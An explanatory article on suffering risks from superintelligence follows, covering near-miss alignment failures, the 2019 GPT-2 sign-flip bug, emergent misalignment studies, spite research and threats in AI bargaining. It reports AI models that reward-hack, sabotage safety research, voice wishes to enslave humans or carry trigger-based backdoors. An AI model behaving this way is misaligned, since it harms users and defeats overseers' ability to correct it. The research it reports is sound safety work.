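# Risks of astronomical suffering as a reason to forgo superintelligence

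## The argument for forgoing superintelligence because of extreme suffering

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Arguments about whether to build it usually weigh the prospect of a flourishing future against the risk of human extinction. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk that civilisation, or whatever succeeds it, survives but the future contains far more suffering than all of Earth's history so far. Superintelligence could lead to such a future in several ways. People who think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness may see even a small chance of this as reason enough never to build superintelligence.

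Forgoing superintelligence is a much stronger demand than pausing its development. A pause ends on some date or when some condition is met, such as having a reliable method of control, and its supporters may want superintelligence as much as anyone. Someone who wants to forgo superintelligence has to accept the baseline future permanently. This is whatever would happen if nobody ever built superintelligence, including the happiness and suffering that future would contain. Much of the argument depends on the baseline's suffering, which is easy to forget because the suffering feared from superintelligence is so horrifying.

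The moral half of the argument rests on suffering-focused views, which are ethical views that give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Some give it only modestly more weight, while others hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. Classical utilitarianism is not suffering-focused, because it counts happiness and suffering equally and aims for the greatest total of happiness minus suffering.

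### What counts as an s-risk

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. They cite estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds if those minds ran on computers, and that humanity might eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If populations came anywhere near that size, even a tiny share of terrible lives would add up to more suffering than has ever existed on Earth.

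They distinguish three types of outcome. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, some fraction of the population at some point in time suffers hellishly, and the population is so large that this fraction's suffering alone overwhelms all of Earth's history. Take 10^25 minds around one star, with one in a thousand of them in torment. That makes 10^22 minds in torment, close to a hundred billion for every human being who has ever lived, while the other 999 in each thousand may be perfectly content. (Counting the animals of the past shrinks the margin, by an amount nobody knows.)

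A *net suffering outcome* is one where, at some point, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. Sotala and Gloor illustrate this with a deliberately crude score that gives +1 for a mostly happy life, −1 for a mostly unhappy life, and 0 for never existing. A planet with four billion happy people and six billion unhappy ones scores minus two billion, so by this score an empty planet would be better.

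That imbalance might be temporary. A *pan-generational net suffering outcome* is one where the balance is negative across everyone who will ever live. Suppose the ten billion people on that planet have a hundred billion descendants. If ninety billion of the descendants are happy and ten billion unhappy, the final tally is 94 billion happy people against 16 billion unhappy, so the balance ends up positive. If only forty billion of them are happy, the tally is 44 billion against 66 billion, which is a pan-generational net suffering outcome.

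The types overlap. The two "net" types depend on numbers of individuals, while the astronomical type depends on the amount of suffering. The planet in the example is therefore a net suffering outcome but far from an s-risk, and the star with its 10^22 tormented minds is an s-risk but not a net suffering outcome. The types do help show where different moral views start to object. Sotala and Gloor expect classical utilitarians to dislike the astronomical and net types but think they might accept them in exchange for still more happiness; they would want to avoid only the pan-generational type under all circumstances. A person with a suffering-focused view may refuse that trade much earlier.

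An s-risk can come true in a future that is happy on balance. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks, gives the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. Happy beings would outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one, and a classical utilitarian would consider this future very good. LessWrong's wiki entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* treats s-risks as a kind of existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an event that destroys intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. That definition fits a universe of misery well enough, but it doesn't fit Althaus and Gloor's example, where hardly any of the potential is lost. They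 therefore call it an s-risk and not an existential risk.

Optimism about the future as a whole does not remove the worry about s-risks, because a person can expect far more happiness than suffering and still think enormous suffering quite likely.

### The argument in steps

Most of the materials for the argument come from writers on s-risks. In order, the steps are these:

1. Superintelligence makes extreme suffering possible by several routes. An attempt to give AI human values might almost succeed and go wrong in some terrible way; AI systems might use suffering as a threat in conflicts with one another; an AI, or an economy that runs on AI, might create vast numbers of digital minds and neglect them; and people who stay in control might use the technology cruelly.
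2. Because of these routes, a future with superintelligence holds more expected suffering than the baseline future does.
3. The outcome may be irreversible, so that nobody could correct the mistake after seeing it.
4. The happiness that humanity gives up by forgoing superintelligence does not make up for the suffering it avoids.
5. Therefore forgoing superintelligence gains more than it loses.

"Expected" here means averaged over possible futures, with each future weighted by its probability. The argument does not require anyone to believe that extreme suffering is the likely result. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an astronomical amount of suffering can dominate the average, which gives the argument its force and also makes many people distrust it.

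Some steps in the argument support its conclusion more than others. Identifying several routes to disaster shows only what is possible. Someone could accept that they all exist and still deny that superintelligence makes things worse on average, because the same technology might also end a great deal of suffering. Sotala and Gloor's "Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering" considers both possibilities. It describes a superintelligence that becomes a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. Such a superintelligence could prevent suffering that competition or human cruelty would otherwise cause if it had the right values, but with the wrong values it could cause suffering that nobody else could stop.

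### The comparison as a formula

Let dH be the expected happiness that superintelligence adds to the baseline future, and dS the expected suffering that it adds. Either can be negative, if superintelligence would on average destroy happiness or relieve suffering. Let k be the exchange rate, the number of units of happiness that a given view requires to make up for one unit of suffering. For a classical utilitarian k is 1, and on suffering-focused views it is higher. Building superintelligence then changes the expected value of the future by

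dH − k × dS

and forgoing is better whenever this quantity is below zero, that is, whenever k × dS is greater than dH. If dS is positive, dividing both sides by it gives the condition

**k > dH / dS**

People have reason to forgo superintelligence if they require more happiness to outweigh each unit of suffering than superintelligence can be expected to supply. If superintelligence added a hundred units of happiness for each unit of suffering, only people with an exchange rate above 100 would have reason to forgo it.

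Giving suffering more weight strengthens the argument only if dS is positive. If dS is zero, k drops out of the condition, so the weight placed on suffering makes no difference. If dS is negative, superintelligence relieves more suffering than it causes, and a higher k strengthens the case for building it. Someone who cares only about suffering might then be the most eager to see it built.

The quantity dS is the sum of the suffering each route in premise 1 would cause, multiplied by that route's probability, minus any suffering superintelligence would prevent. Premise 2 is the claim that dS is positive. Premise 4 is the inequality itself, where dH is the happiness forgone and k is the moral weight. Premise 3, irreversibility, has no variable of its own. It increases dS because suffering that nobody can end keeps accumulating, but it likewise increases dH if nobody can undo a good outcome.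 More distinctively, irreversibility gives a reason to wait.

Althaus and Gloor state a similar condition. They write that efforts to reduce the risk of extinction are good by one's own values only if the ratio of happiness to suffering one expects in the future is greater than one's exchange rate. They can use totals because they compare a future with, roughly speaking, no future. Forgoing superintelligence still leaves a populated world, so the comparison has to use the differences between two futures. A future with superintelligence could contain a dreadful amount of suffering, and dS would still be negative if the baseline future contained more.

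Althaus and Gloor also thought the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering was above one, plausibly well above, for someone who gives extreme happiness and extreme suffering equal weight. They added that the median future is less likely to be positive, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios with vast amounts of it. If superintelligence adds happiness and suffering in a similar ratio, a classical utilitarian has no reason to forgo it, so the argument depends on its suffering-focused premise.

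The formula's single number k cannot represent every view. For people who hold that nothing compensates for torture-level suffering, no finite k is high enough, and any increase in the expected amount of such suffering is reason enough to forgo superintelligence. The formula also treats superintelligence as one thing that people either build or don't, although dH and dS are averages over many ways of building it. If research makes the worst outcomes less likely, dS falls, and the exchange rate needed to justify forgoing superintelligence rises. Someone who would forgo it today might therefore accept it in fifty years. The argument supports forgoing it permanently only if dS will stay too high relative to dH however long people work on the problem, which is a much stronger claim than any of the five steps.

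### The history of the idea, and who draws the conclusion

Bostrom gave existential risk its usual definition in 2002. He included a severity labelled "hellish", one step beyond "terminal", in a later chart of risks, but Sotala and Gloor point out that he placed no concrete outcomes under it. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, wrote about extreme suffering in the future in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2013), and Althaus and Gloor credit him with essentially coining the term "suffering risks". In a 2016 essay, Althaus and Gloor argued for separating these risks from extinction risks, because discussions of existential risk lumped together futures with no one in them and futures full of misery. Sotala and Gloor published their paper in the journal *Informatica* a year later.

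Later work has mostly refined the categories of s-risks and looked for ways to reduce them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that arises as a by-product of large projects, suffering inflicted on purpose, and suffering that occurs in nature without anyone's intervention. More recently, the discussion has moved towards policy. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026), Jon Leighton and David Veldran argue that an AI could be faithfully aligned with present-day values and still preserve or amplify the cruelties that people now tolerate. *The case for suffering focused AI governance* starts from the premise that AI could substantially reduce suffering or increase it on an astronomical scale.

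Most of this literature does not conclude that humanity should forgo superintelligence. Sotala and Gloor recommend work on aligning AI with human values, fail-safe mechanisms for when alignment fails, and research into suffering itself. Althaus and Gloor ask people who worry about s-risks to cooperate with those who want humanity to have a cosmic future, rather than fight them. In *Thoughts on AI pause* (2024), Magnus Vinding, who writes on suffering-focused ethics, finds it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would be beneficial overall, from a suffering-focused perspective or nearly any other impartial one.

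The writers who come closest to the conclusion stop short of it in different ways. *AI doomers should raise hell*, a LessWrong post, uses s-risks to argue for restraint and proposes the rule "never build AI systems that can cause sustained human suffering". Read strictly, the rule might exclude any superintelligence. But the post is largely about persuasion. Its author concedes that s-risks are less probable than extinction and recommends talking about them because powerful people seem unmoved by the prospect of death. This does not show that the suffering avoided outweighs the happiness lost.

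In Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greg Colbourn called for a global stop to frontier AI development until there is a consensus on safety. Colbourn, a donor to and advocate for Pause AI, a group that promotes a global moratorium, took this position chiefly because he put the chance of death from superintelligence at about 90%. Elsewhere on the forum, supporters of a moratorium have argued that it would also lower s-risks. The stop Colbourn proposed could last a very long time, but it is still a pause because it would end once there was a consensus on safety.

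A 2021 proposal by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger is closer in motive. He called for a global moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology", research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because of the suffering that might result. The moratorium targets artificial experience rather than intelligence, so a superintelligence that felt nothing could fall outside it and still cause suffering in others.

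## How almost-successful alignment could produce suffering

Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue what people want it to pursue. People usually think of it as the remedy for the dangers of superintelligence, but an attempt at alignment that almost succeeded could itself lead to an s-risk. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, calls this a near miss: people try to give an AI human values, they come close, and the result is worse than if they had failed completely. (In accident reports the same phrase means an incident that hurt nobody, which is nearly the opposite.)

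### Why almost succeeding could be worse than failing

The standard example of complete alignment failure is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would probably kill everyone, but it would have little reason to create minds like ours, because making paperclips doesn't require them. Human values, however, are largely about minds. People want there to be happy people, and many also care about animals, so an AI with roughly these values would have a reason to create enormous numbers of beings that can feel. If it got some detail wrong, those beings might be miserable.

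Tomasik gives two examples, both of which he considers oversimplified. In *SignFlip*, people have written down humanity's utility function, V, which scores futures higher the more people would value them, and told an AI to maximise it. A cosmic ray then strikes the computer's memory and reverses the sign of V, so the AI maximises −V. It seeks the future that people would find most horrible and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. The more accurately people have specified V, the more precisely the AI can find that future.

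Error-correcting memory would fix an error caused by a cosmic ray, but people also make sign errors. Tomasik thinks sanity checks and independent teams could catch these, though some get through in ordinary life. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign was asked about a suspicious email sent to its chairman, John Podesta. The aide called the email "legitimate" when he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

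In *MisconfiguredMinds*, people ask the AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, and it tries to, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. The brains it builds are a little abnormal and suffer from something like severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Because this suffering is only a side effect, Tomasik expects it to be far less dense than in *SignFlip*, but a cosmos filled with such minds would still be terrifying.

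The safest values to give an AI depend on the kind of error. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, agree with classical utilitarians about which possible future is worst, so reversing either set of values would give the same result. But an AI with negative utilitarian values would never try to fill the universe with happy minds, so it would avoid MisconfiguredMinds.

### When opposing suffering makes it worse

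SignFlip implies that teaching an AI to oppose suffering might increase the expected amount of it. Tomasik illustrates this with a rough calculation. Let M be the most suffering that the reachable universe could contain, and suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of M. An AI that opposes suffering can at best prevent all of this, but if its sign flips, it creates M. If the probability of a flip is p, the expected suffering is at least p × M, compared with a millionth of M if nobody had given the AI any view about suffering. In expectation, the attempt does more harm than good whenever p is greater than one in a million. If p is one in a hundred thousand, the attempt multiplies the expected suffering by at least ten.

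The same reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants more of something rare. Most futures contain few paperclips compared with the number that could exist, so a paperclip enthusiast whose AI turned into a paperclip minimiser would lose almost nothing. Suffering is also rare compared with what is possible, but people who oppose it want less of it, so they have little to gain and a lot to lose.

The figure of one in a million is only an illustration. If the default future contained a thousandth of M, the probability of a flip would have to exceed one in a thousand, and nobody has a good estimate of either number. Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering does good, at least among people who might research such questions, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI's goals. His calculation compares two ways of building an AI. In the choice between building superintelligence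 and forgoing it, the risk of a flip adds p × M to dS, the expected suffering that superintelligence adds to the baseline future, and this term could be large even if p is tiny.

### Near-miss risk and the amount of alignment research

Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most revenue somewhere in between. With no alignment research, AI development doesn't aim at human values and the risk of a near miss is about zero. With perfect alignment research, the AI ends up with those values and the risk is zero again. Between these extremes, the risk rises to a peak and then falls. More alignment research therefore increases near-miss risk if humanity is short of the peak and reduces it if humanity is past it.

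The curve is a poor guide to action because nobody knows where it peaks. It does support an argument for forgoing superintelligence, since never building it would keep near-miss risk at zero. A paperclip maximiser would also avoid a near miss, but it would probably kill everyone. Tomasik more modestly suggests that people who worry about near misses would probably achieve more by researching how to avoid them than by trying to increase or decrease alignment research as a whole.

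The curve also leaves out every other source of suffering, and Tomasik doubts that near misses are clearly the worst kind of failure overall. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have understood human values well enough to avoid creating anyone in the very worst agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate creatures in agony if that were useful for its calculations. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand what sentience is and create much less of it than a correctly aligned AI would. Even a correctly aligned AI could cause suffering if the human values it followed were bad. But Tomasik also thinks that SignFlip and more realistic errors like it could be so terrible that they dominate the comparison even at very low probabilities. He says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

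### The sign error of 2019

A sign error occurred at OpenAI while researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people liked. Human labellers picked the best of four samples at a time, and the training rewarded the model for writing more text like the samples they picked. A "KL penalty" kept the model's writing close to natural language.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how a reorganisation of the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty term in the training objective, so the model kept writing natural language while pursuing the lowest ratings. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, which OpenAI called "maximally bad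 output". The team was asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

This is SignFlip on a very small scale, and here too the clear instructions about what to avoid determined what the model produced. But anyone who read a few samples would have noticed the error, and OpenAI suggested that letting any labeller halt training could have prevented the episode. A flipped sign in a superintelligence would matter only if nobody noticed it before the system became too powerful to stop, or if it happened after that point.

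### Emergent misalignment

Training can also turn a model against its intended values even when the training code has no bugs. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned finished language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, by training them a little further on a narrow task. In each training example, a user who seems inexperienced asks for code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning the flaw.

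The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as it was trained to do. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none, according to Nature Asia's summary of a later article on the work. The fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave malicious advice. When the researchers asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it listed leading Nazis and explained each choice. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk took part in the work. The later article, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

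In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of the researchers, described several control experiments that narrowed down the cause. When the team removed the security holes from the training code, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The code was still insecure, so the misalignment apparently came from the deception. In another version, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the general misalignment appeared only with the trigger.

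Evans's tentative explanation is that an assistant who is honest and kind about everything except Python code would be a strange character that hardly ever appears in the text models learn from. A generally malicious character is much more familiar, so training produces it more easily. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) interprets the effect as the erosion of earlier safety training. But Evans reported in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment* that the effect is even stronger, under the same test, in base models, which have little safety training to erode because they have not yet been trained to be assistants.

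Later work has found the effect in more ordinary circumstances. Evans describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model much as the company normally does, but included some coding tasks on which it could cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, and when the researchers used it to help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that standard alignment training then made the model behave well in chat but not on tasks where it acted by itself. The training data doesn't even have to be harmful. In a 2025 experiment by the Center on Long-Term Risk, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after fine-tuning that taught it only to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture.

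Cheating doesn't always have this effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned through trial and error to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored, but showed basically no other misalignment. Evans also stresses that even the models that go bad change only partly, so the same model may give a malicious answer to a question and then a decent one when asked again.

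That inconsistency makes the problem harder to detect than the GPT-2 bug. A model can pass standard safety tests and still misbehave in response to triggers the testers don't know about, as Qureshi notes in a summary of the Evans interview. Starting from a better-behaved model doesn't seem to help much either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a model trained on extra text favourable to alignment. It was less misaligned at first, but fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets still made it broadly misaligned.

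### Research on spiteful and sadistic traits

Most misaligned behaviour doesn't come from a desire to make anyone suffer. A model that lies to get a higher score is dangerous, but a cruel one would pose a much greater s-risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) therefore puts more emphasis on traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. The Center used to study these traits mainly in connection with conflict between AI systems, but it now also considers AIs that might want to create suffering for other reasons. Its researchers would rather a misaligned AI were indifferent to people than malicious, which is the same point Tomasik makes with his comparison to the paperclip maximiser.

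In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a report from 2023, Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton define spite as a preference for frustrating others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. Training might produce it in several ways:

- If developers select the AI that scores highest relative to its rivals, harming the rivals is a direct way to win.
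- A reputation for spite can be useful, because others give in to an agent that seems willing to bear heavy costs in a fight.
- An AI that imitates people may pick up their vengefulness, which is far more common in humans than a general wish to harm others.
- Some useful lesson may generalise badly, as when a habit of punishing cheats turns into a liking for punishment.

Proposed remedies include replacing some zero-sum games in training with other tasks that teach the same skills, and judging AIs by their absolute scores.

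There is still little evidence that this happens in practice. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (Cook, 2025) mentions experiments on whether training AIs on games with a fixed total to divide makes them spiteful in general, but the Center had not published them as of December 2025. Its published experiments deal with emergent misalignment more broadly. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing poems. After this training, GPT-4.1 fantasised about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands.

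The Center has also worked on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. During training, researchers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and they leave it out when they test the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, training changes the model's general character less. This reduced emergent misalignment but left a backdoor, since prompts similar to the instruction could still bring out the bad trait. In a 2026 paper, the Center's researchers and others largely closed that backdoor by training on a small share of examples they were confident were safe, paired with a variety of other prompts.

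### Whether a modern AI has anything to flip

SignFlip assumes that the AI has a utility function, but nobody writes one into today's language models. An online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (*What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*) describes modern AIs as having a complicated collection of drives, and argues that an AI may have a concept of goodness that doesn't govern what it does. In that case, reversing the concept would not produce a cosmic torturer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) similarly describes an AI assistant as something like a character in a story that the model is generating.

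The best reply is that a model can contain something reversible other than a utility function. Soligo (2025) describes experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model that found a direction in its internal activity, a list of 5,120 numbers, corresponding to misaligned answers. Adding this direction made a well-behaved model misaligned, and removing it made a misaligned model behave well again. The same direction worked on models that had become misaligned through different training data, such as bad medical advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four openly available models and found internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Adjusting individual features raised the rate of misaligned answers in a well-behaved model to as much as 62%.

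In a comment quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, by the blogger TheZvi, Yudkowsky suggested that the original result might reveal a "central good-evil discriminator". He thought it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 up to then, because it meant that the various things people want from an AI are linked, which could keep AIs useful for longer before they became dangerous. But if good traits are linked, a single change can move all of them in the wrong direction.

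Even so, these experiments reverse something much cruder than V. To TheZvi, the models seem to do whatever sounds most evil at the moment, without any strategy. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a model on six kinds of harmful data and found that some of the resulting models gave harmful answers while still describing themselves as aligned. SignFlip requires an AI that pursues suffering competently and persistently, and nobody has observed anything like that.

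The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025) concedes that such results may not carry over to superintelligence if powerful AI comes from a different kind of training, or if its character is too alien for human intuition. They would also matter less if AI became a perfectly rational maximiser, whose utility function, beliefs and decision theory determined all its behaviour. But such an AI would have a utility function whose sign could be flipped, so the objection to SignFlip would no longer apply.

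The objection does not apply to MisconfiguredMinds, because a slight misunderstanding is enough. People cause near misses of this kind without having utility functions. Tomasik's example is a Buddhist custom of freeing doomed animals, which has grown into a trade because people care enough about animals to pay for it. Organisations order birds in bulk to release, and hunters trap birds to supply them and then catch the same birds again.

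### Keeping an AI's goals far from their opposite

*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) proposed a remedy for SignFlip years before these experiments. It uses "hyperexistential risk" for any AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips, and it recommends designs that no small error could turn into such an AI. An AI that contains an exact copy of V breaks this rule, because a single minus sign separates it from an AI that maximises −V. The copy would also give anyone who wanted to extort the AI a precise description of the most effective threat.

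The full article, on the website Arbital, considers guarding against a flipped sign with a decoy, which Yudkowsky thinks would fail. People would give the AI the utility function U = V + W, where W assigns the lowest utility to something harmless and bizarre, such as a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But the only reason anyone would make such a paper is that W singles it out, so a clever AI that wanted to avoid the paper would delete W from the next version of itself. W might last longer if it penalized an event that happens now and then anyway, but people would have to set the penalty low enough that the AI didn't neglect everything else to prevent that event.

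Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to avoid teaching an early superintelligent system which fates are worse than death. The system would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators had not approved, so nobody would try to teach it the whole of human values. If people had to label examples of bad outcomes, they could give death and everything worse the same label. Flipping the sign of the AI's goals might still lead it to kill everyone, but would not make it aim for torture. Yudkowsky thinks an AI's design can be kept far from any that would produce fates worse than death, because few designs would do so, whereas any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close in design to one that would destroy it.

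Two readers commenting on Arbital point out problems with this solution. An AI that cannot tell death from something worse will not choose death when those are the only options. It is also hard to see how an AI could learn what people value without learning what they dislike, since it learns both by comparing the same outcomes. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains a lot of cruelty, so developers who start from one can't withhold the information that Yudkowsky wants to leave out. Vetter and colleagues trace the features behind emergent misalignment to this stage of training.

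In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) makes a broader case for "fail-safe" measures, which limit the damage if alignment fails. He argues that avoiding very bad outcomes might be much easier than getting everything right. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* lists some possible designs. Developers could set a tripwire by making it look as if the AI could gain a great deal from causing vast suffering, then shutting it down if it tries. A superintelligence might recognise the trap, though. They could also give the AI a cautious backup goal for when its main goal fails, if they found a way to detect the failure. Finally, they could test new systems with simple goals that would not lead to astronomical suffering even if the system escaped.

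Another proposal is to build a rule against causing suffering into the AI's goals, because the AI would have a reason to remove a rule that was outside its goals and obstructed them. But a rule within its goals has to identify suffering, so a flipped sign could make the AI aim to cause it. A separate detector that can only shut the AI down would be safer in this respect, because a sign error there would disable a safeguard without giving the AI a new aim.

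## How conflict between AI systems could produce suffering

An AI with the right values could still contribute to enormous suffering if another powerful agent wanted something from it. The other agent might threaten whatever the AI cares about most, and if the AI cares about sentient beings, the most effective threat is to hurt them. This could happen just because the two agents fail to reach an agreement that both would have preferred, as people have throughout history, even if nobody builds a cruel AI or reverses the sign of an AI's goals.

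### Why agents fight when both would rather settle

Wars are destructive, so both sides could do better by settling beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives three reasons why rational leaders might still fight. Each side may have private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to lie about it. The sides may be unable to bind themselves to a deal that one of them would later want to break. Or the dispute may be over something that can't be divided, though Fearon finds this less convincing because states can usually offer payments or concessions on other matters.

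A numerical example shows how private information leads to war. Two agents dispute a resource worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. One agent, the proposer, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the other, the receiver. The receiver is either weak and would win 30% of wars, or strong and would win 70%. The probability that it is weak is 0.7, and only the receiver knows which type it is.

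A weak receiver expects 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from a war, so it accepts any offer of at least 20. A strong receiver expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, so it refuses any offer below 60. The proposer therefore only needs to consider offering 20 or 60.

| Offer | If the receiver is weak (70%) | If the receiver is strong (30%) | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Accepts; proposer keeps 40 | Accepts; proposer keeps 40 | 40 |
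| 20 | Accepts; proposer keeps 80 | Refuses; proposer expects 20 from war | 62 |

The proposer offers 20, and war follows 30% of the time, even though a peaceful split existed in every case. Against a strong receiver, for instance, both sides would have preferred any split that gave the receiver between 60 and 80. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. Offering 20 is still the proposer's best choice here, because it does better on average whenever the chance of facing a weak receiver is above one in three.

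To prevent the war, the strong receiver would have to prove its strength, because a weak one would also claim to be strong to get 60 instead of 20. But the strong receiver gets 60 whether it proves its strength or fights, so it has no reason to reveal anything, especially military secrets. Only the proposer would gain from the proof, since its average payoff would rise from 62 to 68.

Risking war can become a worse choice when war is more destructive. If war cost each side 40, the proposer could guarantee peace by offering 30 and keeping 70, whereas offering nothing and risking war would yield only 67 on average. More destructive weapons may therefore make this kind of war less likely but more harmful if it happens.

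War can also break out when neither side has any secrets. Suppose one agent is quickly gaining power and its rival expects to be at the stronger agent's mercy within a year. Both would prefer a deal in which the rising agent promises to be moderate, but once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise, so the rival attacks while it still can. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war, which is worrying if AI capabilities grow quickly. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) cites an experiment by Quek in which people playing a war game fought much more often when they couldn't make enforceable commitments.

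Powell also argues that private information explains long wars poorly, because each side learns what the other can do within a few years of fighting. Suffering that lasts for ages adds up to far more than suffering that ends quickly, so for s-risks, the inability to make binding promises may be a greater danger than private information.

Indivisible stakes are largely a commitment problem too. Two countries that want the same holy site could draw lots for it, with the odds set to each side's chance of winning a war, and both would avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser may not accept the result. Clifton suggests that the parties could honour the outcome of a war simulator they both trust, but this also works only if they can commit to it.

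### Commitment races

AI systems that are better at making commitments would have less trouble with broken promises, but each would also have a reason to lock in its demands, and the punishment for refusing them, before the other did. Clifton, using a term from Daniel Kokotajlo, calls this a commitment race. The danger resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

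*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a simple case in which two AIs each build a successor that will insist on 60% of some resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may finish before either finds out. The demands then add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down. Each AI could include a clause that cancels its demand if the other has already made an incompatible one. But a rival that learned of the clause could exploit it by demanding more, so each AI may prefer to leave it out.

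An AI might even refuse to look at its rival's commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains that a rival makes an aggressive commitment to influence the other side, so an AI can discourage it by visibly making itself unable to learn of it. The rival may do the same, and then both choose without knowing what the other has committed to.

### How threats lead to suffering

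Threats are more worrying than wars that only destroy resources, which are not s-risks, or wars between machines that feel nothing, which might not hurt anyone. In an example of Clifton's, a target that gives in to a threat loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Once the target has refused, the threatener only loses by carrying out the threat, so a rational target might ignore it. To be believed, the threatener has to commit itself in advance, perhaps by building a successor that will carry out the threat regardless, or earn a reputation by carrying out earlier threats.

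A threatener has to hurt someone only when a target refuses to give in. With these payoffs, threats are profitable as long as the target gives in more than two times in seven. A threatener could therefore expect most of its threats to fail, carry out every one that did, and still come out ahead.

Suppose the target cares about sentient beings. The threatener could threaten to harm beings that already exist, or to create new minds and torment them. If digital minds can suffer, the second threat requires only computers, and the threatener can make it as large as its hardware allows. It would have no reason to threaten a paperclip maximiser this way, because the maximiser wouldn't care, so the worst outcome becomes possible because of humane values, as with SignFlip.

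Punishment can have the same effect. Clifton describes a strategy for enforcing cooperation in which an agent that catches its partner cheating switches to minimising the partner's utility. If the partner has human values, the agent would then act roughly like the AI in SignFlip. Clifton considers the strategy extremely dangerous, and it does badly in studies of repeated games.

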